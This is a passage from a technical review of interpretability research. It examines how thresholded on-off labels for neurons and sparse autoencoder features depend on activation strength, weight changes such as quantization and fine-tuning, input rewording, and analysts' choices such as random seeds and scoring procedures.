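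La Rosa and colleagues judged by hand that about 85% of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement is subjective. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because five descriptions of a neuron are more likely to include an unrelated pair than one is.

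*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a clearer case in ResNet-50, a larger image network. Neuron 136 activates most strongly on pictures of snow and skiing, and more weakly on pictures of dogs. A low threshold therefore includes both kinds of picture, and raising it excludes the dogs.

They also measured how much the weaker activations matter. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image, in either direction. Then they ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

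| Most activating images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

A label that is on only for the top 0.2% of images is off for the images that account for 98.5% of the neuron's effect. Strong activations do matter more, since an image in the top 0.2% has more than seven times the effect of an average image.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts a graded activation. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. On ResNet-50, predictions from the better version of their method had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice that of the best earlier method they tested. Part of the gain may come from using several concepts instead of one. Predicting degrees of activation helps, but these neurons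 are still hard to describe. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones, the score was only 0.07, where 0 is the score for always using the neuron's average and 1 is the score for a perfect prediction.

### Ranges instead of thresholds

If a neuron responds to different concepts at different strengths, a researcher could give each concept its own range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, did this for four language models. They ran labelled texts through each model, such as news articles about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology, and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each topic. The plots were roughly bell-shaped, and for the neurons that responded most strongly to a topic, the curves for different topics had different centres and limited overlap. If μ is the mean activation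 for a topic and σ the standard deviation, the topic's range is

$$[\,\mu - \tau\sigma,\;\; \mu + \tau\sigma\,]$$

With τ set to 2.5, the range covers about 98.8% of a bell curve. For one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, texts near the mean of the technology range were about microchips. Texts near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and one near the bottom mentioned marathon racers. Raising a single threshold on this neuron would exclude the marathon text first and then the microchip texts, leaving those about subscription plans, so a label that picks out the microchip texts needs both a lower and an upper limit.

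Such ranges can still overlap a good deal. Suppose technology texts have a mean activation of 3 and business texts a mean of 4.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. With τ = 2.5, the ranges are 2 to 4 and 3.5 to 5.5, and about a tenth of the texts on each topic fall inside the other topic's range. The ranges stop overlapping only when the means are five standard deviations apart.

To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make the models fail on one topic without making them worse at the others. They set the chosen neurons to zero either on every text or only when an activation fell inside the target topic's range. The table shows the loss of accuracy on news articles, where 1 would be a fall from 100% to 0%.

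| Model | Target topic, whole neuron | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole neuron | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |

The two methods had similar results on the target topic because the range contains nearly all of that topic's activations, so they do almost the same thing to its texts. The evidence for the narrower method comes from the other topics, where it left enough activations unchanged to preserve some accuracy. In GPT-2 this more than halved the accuracy loss, although the model's confidence on those topics fell further than with the whole-neuron method. In Llama-3.2-3B the other topics still lost nearly half their accuracy, so their activations must often have fallen inside the target's range. In BERT, an older language model, neither method reduced accuracy on the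 other topics, so there was no loss for the ranges to reduce.

A range label is still a yes-or-no label, since an activation is either inside the range or outside it. These results therefore count against using one threshold per neuron, but leave open whether a well-chosen set of yes-or-no labels would be enough.

### The strongest activations as evidence

A high threshold works well for a different question, which is whether a text or picture contains a concept at all. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied directions in activation space that researchers associate with a concept, usually with the help of labelled examples. They scored each token (in a picture, a small patch) by how far its activations lie along the direction. Many tokens that belong to a concept had unremarkable scores. In a collection of pictures of surfaces, only about 40% of a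 concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the other tokens, even in the layer that separated the two groups best.

Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present if at least one token scored above a threshold. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this rule reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging the scores of all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold. They call these tokens SuperActivators.

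A threshold works best when it excludes at least 90% of the tokens about a concept, because one passing token is enough to detect the concept in a text. If a text has 50 tokens, all about joy, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If tokens in other texts pass 0.1% of the time, a 50-token text without joy sets off a false alarm 5% of the time. Lowering the threshold until 40% of joyful tokens and 2% of the others pass can raise detection by only half a percentage point, but it raises false alarms to 64%. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but a high threshold has an advantage for the same reason.

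Goldberg and colleagues trace the strong scores to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Suppose a head both responds to a concept's direction and writes its output along it. In a simplified model without noise, the gap Δ between two tokens' scores grows from layer l to the next as

$$\Delta^{(l+1)} = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta^{(l)}$$

Here γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept, and V is positive and larger when the scores are more spread out. If λγV were 0.2 in every layer, a gap of 1 would grow to about 6.2 after ten layers. When a few scores are already far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow faster than the others, which produces a long upper tail.

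SAE features were an exception, as detection was about equally good for them whatever share of the tail passed the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training, by driving most activations to zero, already has some of the effect of a high threshold.

SAE features can still be noisy at low activations. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examines a feature that predicts "board" when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text, as when "black" appears again after "blackboard". The paper compares the feature with a simple rule for these cases. The two agreed closely except at the weakest activations, where the feature was sometimes active on text that didn't fit the rule. A threshold slightly above zero would suit this feature well.

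For other features, weak activations seem to have a related but broader meaning. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE on a model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature's strongest activations were on words about nuclear weapons, while activations between 1.58 and 2.02 were on words such as "troops" and "threat". Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to space probes, but also to the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. Their tool ranks features by the texts that activate them at any strength, so it counts "shuttled" the same as the Space Shuttle. Kerrigan and colleagues list this as a limitation. They chose the two features as illustrations and did not measure how common the pattern is.

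A high threshold would remove the stray "shuttled", but it would also remove "troops", which may be a weaker instance of what the nuclear feature represents. A researcher looking for articles about nuclear weapons can ignore "troops", but a description of everything the feature responds to has to include it.

The results on tails and on ranges are compatible. Goldberg and colleagues mostly started with a concept and looked for a direction that fits it, so the highest scores should belong to that concept. Haider and colleagues started with a neuron, whose highest activations may not belong to the concept a researcher has in mind. The high threshold also works for whole texts but not for single tokens. If it excludes 90% of the tokens about joy, it wrongly labels most of them "off".

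### Features trained without degrees

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained features that could only be 0 or 1, instead of discarding the activation strengths after training. They suspected that the exact activation strengths of ordinary features contain information that nobody can interpret. They worked mainly with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict the output of one part of a language model from that part's input.

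On a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, the average on-off feature was at least as easy to explain as the average graded one. But the model predicted text less well with an on-off transcoder in place of the original part than with a graded one. Some on-off features were also hard to interpret because they were on extremely often, in one case for more than half of all tokens. No graded feature was on for more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was on, the on-off features often scored worse than the graded ones. They suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into the very frequent features.

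A single run on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, was more favourable to on-off features. On one of the two tests, they had a weighted score of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for graded features. Quirke and colleagues still advise against on-off features for most purposes. They propose mixing the two kinds, since some concepts are a matter of degree and others are not.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction between its on-off autoencoder and the standard ones it tested. Other labels may supply the information that a single label leaves out. One on-off feature distinguishes only two cases, but ten of them have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to record a number to three digits.

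### Counting characters with ten features

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, shows how several features can share one quantity. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the last word of the sentence, "aluminum.", needs ten more with its space. The model correctly starts a new line. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the length of the line from the lengths of its tokens.

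Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One is on from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two features are on at once. The ranges get wider as the count rises. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. The ten features' graded activations reproduced the curve closely, with mild kinks near the points where a single feature dominates.

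Suppose we keep only the list of features that are on. If each of the ten features is on over one unbroken range, the ranges have 20 ends, which divide the counts into at most 21 stretches. Each stretch contains about seven counts on average, all with the same list. If we know only that the 35–55 feature is on, the count could be any of 21 values.

This loss adds to uncertainty that is already there. The classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the model's activations had a typical error of 5 characters. With 21 equal stretches, guessing the middle of the right one would add an error of about 2 characters. If the two errors are independent, the total is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4. In this best case, the full list of labels is almost as informative as the graded activations, although a single label is much less informative.

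The model estimates how many characters remain in a line by adding the outputs of several attention heads, which are ambiguous individually. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its output alone would not show whether a ten-character word fits. The other heads' outputs vary most over different ranges, and the sum distinguishes all the relevant values.

Other continuous quantities follow a similar pattern. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and tested how their features responded to years, days of the week, temperatures and colours. Most features responded smoothly over a limited part of a quantity and overlapped with one another, and the SAEs used many more features for each quantity than its geometry required. For years, some features responded to the last digit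 and others to the decade.

The arrangement of the features affects how precisely their labels identify a year. In an idealised case, ten features mark the last digit and ten mark the decade. The labels "ends in 7" and "1980s" together then give 1987, and the 20 labels can identify every year of a century. If 20 features instead cover overlapping ranges of consecutive years, those ranges have only 40 ends, so the labels distinguish at most 41 groups of years. Real features also respond to neighbouring years, so their labels would be less exact.

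On-off labels also preserve information about which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues reduced every activation to on or off and modelled which pairs of features tend to be on together or to exclude each other. From these on-off patterns alone, they recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, though they warn that the method is unreliable when features respond to several things.

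The number of features that cover a quantity isn't a reliable count of its natural divisions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which one feature was a circle. Adding features to cover the circle slightly reduced the training loss, so an SAE may keep dividing a quantity more finely, and possibly learn fewer of the rarer features as a result.

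### Ramps and flat stretches

The ten character features differ from the macro regions of a gas in that their ranges overlap and each feature has a strength as well as an on-off state. They are closer to the blurred regions that Goldstein and colleagues propose. In both cases, whether they determine the underlying quantity depends on the shape of their responses.

Suppose a feature's activation s rises in a straight line from 0 at 40 characters to 1 at 50. For a count c in that range,

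$$s = \frac{c - 40}{10}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 40 + 10s$$

The first feature has an activation of 0.3 only at 43 characters. A second feature stays at 0 up to 44 characters, rises to 1 at 46 and stays there. The last column of the table labels the first feature as on when its activation exceeds 0.4.

| Characters | Steady ramp | Ramp with flat stretches | Label for the steady ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
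| 41 | 0.1 | 0 | off |
| 43 | 0.3 | 0 | off |
| 45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | on |
| 48 | 0.8 | 1 | on |
| 49 | 0.9 | 1 | on |

The count supervenes on the steady ramp, because no two counts share an activation. It does not supervene on the second feature, which has the same value at 41 and 43 and again at 48 and 49. It does not supervene on the label either, because the label has only two values, each shared by a range of counts.

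Real character-count features rise and then fall as the count increases, so one activation can correspond to two different counts. If a feature peaks at 45 characters and falls in a straight line to 0 at 35 and 55, its activation is 0.7 at both 42 and 48. A neighbouring feature that peaks at 55 and falls to 0 at 45 distinguishes the two counts, because its activation is 0 at 42 and 0.3 at 48. At 48 characters, the two activations give the exact count, since 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48. If we reduce both features to on or off with a threshold of zero, both are on from 46 to 54, and we can no longer tell those nine counts apart.

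Supervenience doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the value in practice. On the steady ramp, an error of 0.05 in the activation shifts the estimated count by half a character. If the activation rose by only 0.001 per character, the count would still supervene on it, but the same error would shift the estimate by 50 characters.

A finite set of yes-or-no labels can be enough to determine a line's length, because a line has a whole number of characters. Eight well-placed labels could distinguish all 150 counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied, since they have 256 possible patterns. But the temperature in Ehmann's argument varies continuously, so no finite set of such labels can determine it.

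## When does a small change in the weights change a label?

People often change a network's weights after training, for example by fine-tuning it for a new task or rounding the weights to save memory. A researcher who has labelled the original network's features then needs to know whether the labels still hold.

### Regions of weight space

Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so every point in it is a complete setting of the network. If we fix an input x, a dictionary and a threshold t, the label divides this space into two regions:

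$$\{w : a(x; w) > t\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{w : a(x; w) \le t\}$$

The regions leave no gaps and do not overlap, which makes them the closest counterpart in a network to a partition of phase space.

A neuron with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 5. For other weights w₁ and w₂, the activation is 3w₁ + w₂, as long as that is positive. If the threshold for labeling the neuron "on" is 2, the boundary is the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 2. The nearest point on this line is (1.1, −1.3), about 0.95 away from (2, −1), so any smaller change to the two weights leaves the neuron on.

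If the neuron receives 1 and 3 instead, the boundary becomes the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 2. Each input therefore partitions weight space differently, whereas a gas has a single partition. A gas also crosses boundaries as its molecules move, but a trained network crosses one only when somebody changes its weights.

In a larger network the boundary is usually curved, but for small changes its distance is roughly

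$$\frac{|a(x; w) - t|}{\lVert \nabla_w a(x; w) \rVert}$$

The numerator is the margin, the gap between the activation and the threshold, and the denominator measures how steeply the activation changes with the weights. If two features both have an activation of 2.5 and a threshold of 2, but one activation changes ten times as steeply, that feature is ten times closer to its boundary.

Like a macro value, the label changes abruptly at the boundary. It still supervenes on the weights, but near the boundary it may be true of one network and false of another with almost the same weights.

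### How many labels can flip?

Suppose that a change from w to w′ moves every activation by at most e. A label flips only if the threshold lies between the old activation and the new one, so the old activation must have been within e of t. This gives an upper limit on the share of inputs whose label flips:

$$\text{share flipped} \;\le\; P\big(|a(x; w) - t| \le e\big) \;\approx\; 2e\,p(t)$$

Here p(t) is the density of activations at the threshold t. If p(t) is 0.05, about 0.5% of inputs have activations in an interval of width 0.1 around t.

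With e = 0.1 and a density of 0.05, at most about 1% of labels flip. If the threshold lies between two well-separated peaks, where the density is 0.002, the limit falls to about 0.04%. The same change in the weights can therefore flip 25 times as many labels for one feature as for another.

The true share is usually below the limit, because many activations near the threshold move away from it or don't move far enough to cross it. If the shifts are small and unrelated to the activations, the expected share is about p(t) times the average shift size. For shifts spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average size is 0.05, so if p(t) is also 0.05, the expected share is about 0.25%.

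Most SAE feature activations are exactly zero, so with a threshold of zero nearly every input lies at the threshold and the limit is useless. A JumpReLU activation can also jump from zero to above θᵢ after a tiny change in the weights. In both cases we can apply the argument to the score zᵢ instead of the activation, because the score changes continuously with the weights.

A quantile threshold moves with the activations. If no activation in the reference data moves by more than e, the threshold also moves by at most e, but the gap between an activation and the threshold can change by up to 2e, so the limit doubles to 4e p(t), or 2% in the first example. But if every activation rises by the same amount, the threshold rises with them and no labels change.

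A small share of all labels can also be a large share of the positive ones. Suppose a feature is on for one text in a thousand. If 0.04% of its labels flip, all from on to off, the feature loses 40% of the texts that used to activate it.

### Rounding the weights

For the margin argument, we need to know how far the activations move. Rounding the weights is a good test because it changes nearly all of them slightly. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, did this to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Its weights normally use 16 bits each. An 8-bit weight can have at most 256 different values, and a 4-bit weight only 16.

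Duan ran the original and the rounded model on the same 500,000 tokens, applied the same SAE to both, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Mean correlation | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.97 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.94 | 81% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 28% |
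| 4 | 0.49 | 12% |

With 7 bits the model got slightly better at predicting the test text, even though nearly a fifth of its features did not survive. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the features are intact. Rescaling a neuron can even flip its label without changing the output at all.

With 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Labels probably follow the same pattern, because a shift of a given size is more likely to turn off a feature that is never far above its threshold.

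However, a correlation doesn't measure how many labels flip. If rounding halved every activation of a feature, the correlation would be 1, but an input whose activation fell from 3 to 1.5 would go from on to off at a threshold of 2. Conversely, if a feature's activations are all near 0 or near 8, small random shifts lower the correlation but flip no labels at a threshold of 4. No one appears to have published a count of the labels that flip when a model's weights are rounded.

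Duan also set the smallest 16% of the targeted weights to zero instead of rounding them. This damaged largely the same features as rounding to 6 bits, and only 39% of features survived. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rarely active features survive pruning better than frequently active ones, and suggests that the frequent ones depend on weights that many features share. It matched features to those of an SAE for the pruned model, so differences between the two dictionaries may account for some of the apparent damage.

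Whether a feature counts as having "survived" also depends on a threshold, here a correlation of 0.9. Going from 8 to 6 bits lowers the mean correlation only from 0.97 to 0.89 but halves the number of survivors, because many features drop from just above 0.9 to just below it. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, the share of features that survived 6-bit rounding was 80% with a cut-off of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95.

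Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo similarly argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scores often make abilities such as arithmetic seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. If a model independently gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Raising p steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the training loss falls below a certain level, even when the score is continuous.

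### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights for a purpose, so some labels should change. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematical problems by rewarding correct answers in the right format. They saved 13 versions of the model during training and trained a single Top-K SAE on activations from all of them, so each feature had the same direction in every version. The SAE had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

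The overlap between the set of active features and the original model's set, measured by intersection over union, fell from 1 to 0.716. If a single prompt has that overlap, about 27 of its 32 active features are the same before and after training, and new features replace the other five or so. Ten or eleven labels therefore flip. These are fewer than 0.1% of all the labels for the prompt, but about a sixth of the originally positive labels have become negative.

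The overlap fell smoothly during training. Each label can only flip, but different labels flip at different times, so an average over many of them can change gradually. Du and colleagues found the largest changes close to the model's output, mainly in features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around an answer, so some of the flips reflect what the model had learned to do.

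These figures come from the last token of each prompt in one small model. They don't measure how often labels with a fixed threshold flip, because a Top-K feature can flip when other features' scores change. Training one SAE on all versions of the model also lets the SAE fit the changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) instead uses SAEs trained only on the original model to follow Gemma 3 1B through four fine-tuning tasks. This keeps the dictionary independent of the fine-tuning, but it may lack a direction for anything the model learns later.

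Limiting how far the weights or activations move does not fully control which features turn on. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares two ways to restrain fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. One is a general L2 penalty, and the other penalises adding or removing SAE features. Both kept the model's activations almost identical to the original's by a standard similarity measure, but the second kept more of the original features on. Researchers who need stable labels can therefore train for stability.

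### Rewording the input

The same limit on flipped labels applies when the weights stay fixed and the input changes slightly. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts in several ways. They compared the active features of 27 SAEs, covering eight language models, before and after each change, always at the same place in the original wording.

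| Change | Example | Overlap | Active features that turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped word | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window first | 0.38 | 47% |
| Format | "Prompt:" at the start | 0.38 | 48% |

Adding punctuation turned off nearly a fifth of the active features, and putting the prompt in a different format turned off almost half. Mei and Ma counted any activation other than zero as on, so even the faintest activations affect these figures. Some flips are also correct. A feature for the name "Maya" should turn off when the name changes, and an earlier sentence can change the meaning of a later one.

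A decision that combines many features can be much more stable than the individual labels. Mei and Ma trained two classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from SAE features. Extra context or a different format changed only 6–10% of the classifiers' decisions. Each classifier adds up weighted activations of several hundred features and compares the total with a cut-off. Small changes can cancel out in the sum, and the decision changes only if the total crosses the cut-off. Mei and Ma also prove that leaving features out of the sum does not change the decision if the omitted contributions add up to less than the distance between the remaining total and the cut-off.

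Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features respond to new texts similar to those that already activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activated it. Among 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability in a large SAE, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

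Human raters called 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, and they said the same of 83% of the real examples. Flaws in the new passages therefore don't explain the failures. Tian and colleagues had excluded features that often turned off when they shortened the original passages, so the remaining features may be more stable than most.

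These failures can happen even when the score is not close to the threshold. The paper describes feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics stays off because a more specific one for algebra is on. If the general feature's activation is zero, lowering the threshold slightly would not turn it on. A researcher has to look at the score as well as the label to find out whether the label failed because of the threshold.

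### Comparing regions by free energy

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, asks which regions of weight space are most probable given the training data. It starts from a prior, φ(w), which says how probable each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The theory then compares regions by their free energy. For a region W and n training examples,

$$F(W) = -\log \int_W \exp\big(-n L_n(w)\big)\,\varphi(w)\, dw$$

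where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. The lower a region's free energy, the more probable it is that the weights lie there. When n is large,

$$F(W) \approx nL + \lambda \log n + c$$

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, c stands for smaller terms, and λ is the learning coefficient. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines λ as a volume-scaling exponent, meaning that the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the lowest shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. A smaller λ means that more weights are almost as good as the best.

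A network with only two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, makes this easier to see. The table shows the area in which the loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum.

| Loss above the minimum | Best weights | Area | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | One point | 0.0003 | 1 |
| a² | A line | 0.04 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | Two crossing lines | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same λ, but the crossing adds a logarithmic factor to the area. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses a²b² to illustrate why networks can have far more near-optimal weights than their dimension suggests. Rescaling a ReLU neuron produces such a line of equally good weights.

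Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to recover them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane. In one solution the tips of the arrows form a regular pentagon, which represents five of the inputs, and in another they form a regular hexagon, which represents all six. The paper divides weight space into regions according to how many corners the shape has and how many of the constants bᵢ are positive. The boundaries are sharp because raising one constant from just below zero to just above it moves the network into another region.

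The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, 0.048 instead of 0.069, but a higher λ, 8.5 instead of 7. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its constant can vary in three directions without affecting the loss, and each direction lowers λ by 0.5. By the formula, the pentagon has the lower free energy until there are about 601 training examples, after which the hexagon does. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights according to their probability, they found this crossover between 600 and 700 examples.

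Even here, the probabilities change gradually, and only the identity of the more probable region changes abruptly. By the same formula, the pentagon is about six times as probable as the hexagon with 500 examples, and the hexagon is about six times as probable as the pentagon with 700.

If we move a boundary but keep the best weights well inside their region and let no better ones in, L and λ stay the same, because they depend only on the best weights and their surroundings. The move affects only weights with a higher loss, which contribute very little to the integral when n is large. With 1,000 examples, a loss 0.02 above the minimum reduces a point's contribution by a factor of exp(20), or about 500 million. The boundary's exact position matters less as the training set grows, much as the exact boundary of a macro region matters less to the entropy of a gas with more particles.

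Smaller terms can still matter when n is modest. Without c, the crossover between the pentagon and the hexagon would come at about 445 examples instead of 601. Here c reflects how probable the best weights are under the prior, so moving a boundary elsewhere would not change c.

The result concerns the probability of a whole region, so a small change in the threshold can still change the label of a network near the boundary. If the network's activation is 1.99, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.98 flips its label, no matter how little the free energy changes.

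The theory may not favour either label. Suppose a ReLU neuron is active on some input at the best weights. Rescaling can move its activation to either side of a threshold of 2 without changing the loss or λ, so the "on" and "off" regions can have the same minimum loss and λ. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that when two regions have the same minimum loss, which one is preferred depends on lower-order terms. Here λ is the same too, so the preference depends on c, which depends on the prior. The training data therefore give almost no reason to call the neuron on rather than off.

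All of this describes probabilities over weights, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) approaches the question by deriving a free energy from the training process. One term in this free energy reflects how many settings of the weights produce the same state of the network's function.

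The toy network gives mixed evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained it by gradient descent, it paused at several of the solutions they had identified, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ, as the theory suggests. But they never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the change the theory predicted and their random sampling confirmed.

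## How much does a label depend on the analyst's choices?

A label can change even when the network and the input stay the same. Retraining the SAE with a different random seed, size or dataset produces a new dictionary with new labels. New reference data can flip labels set by a quantile threshold. Using a different model to explain the features changes only the words attached to them.

### Explanation scores

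Language models usually write the labels and score them. Researchers use the scores to decide which features are interpretable and which type of SAE is best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the scores depend on the procedure, using about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

They used four tests, including the simulation and detection tests described earlier. In simulation, the scoring model predicts a feature's activations from its explanation, and the predictions are scored by their correlation with the real activations. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. Purity measures whether the texts that fit the explanation are also the ones with the strongest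 activations.

They then varied the corpus of texts, the random draw of ten examples from the 100 texts that most activate a feature, the explaining model, the phrasing of the explanation, and the SAE architecture. The table shows what percentage of the variance in scores came from each.

| Model and test | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Phrasing | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
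| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the first row. Its main text attributes 59% of the variance to the draw of examples and less than 7% to SAE architecture, while the detailed breakdown in its appendix, which the table follows, gives 50% and 2%. In both, the draw matters far more than the architecture.

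For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The average score over all 239 features also varied, from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Scores within a draw had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, so independent chance variation would shift this average by only about 0.02. Something common to all the features in a draw must have changed, and van der Ben and colleagues point to the held-out texts on which the scoring model makes its predictions.

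The share for architecture may also be small simply because the three types of SAE really are about equally easy to explain. Part of the large share for the corpus is to be expected, because one of the four corpora was computer code, where a feature for English prose should score differently. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

Whether a feature seems dead also depends on the corpus. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active at least once in the sample from the Pile and only 215 in the sample from Wikipedia.

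All of this concerns reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but wrong. So we can't tell whether the features are real from how reliable the scores are.

### Random seeds

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so if features belong to the network, the seed should make little difference to which features the SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

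The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

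By this rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

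Two dictionaries can also divide up the same activations differently without either missing anything. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular features with thresholds of 2, and a point lies 4 units along the diagonal between them. Each feature's activation is 4/√3, or about 2.3, so all three are on. Another SAE might describe the same point equally exactly with a single feature along the diagonal, with an activation of 4. The diagonal's cosine similarity to each of the three directions is 0.58, so it would not count as a match for any of them.

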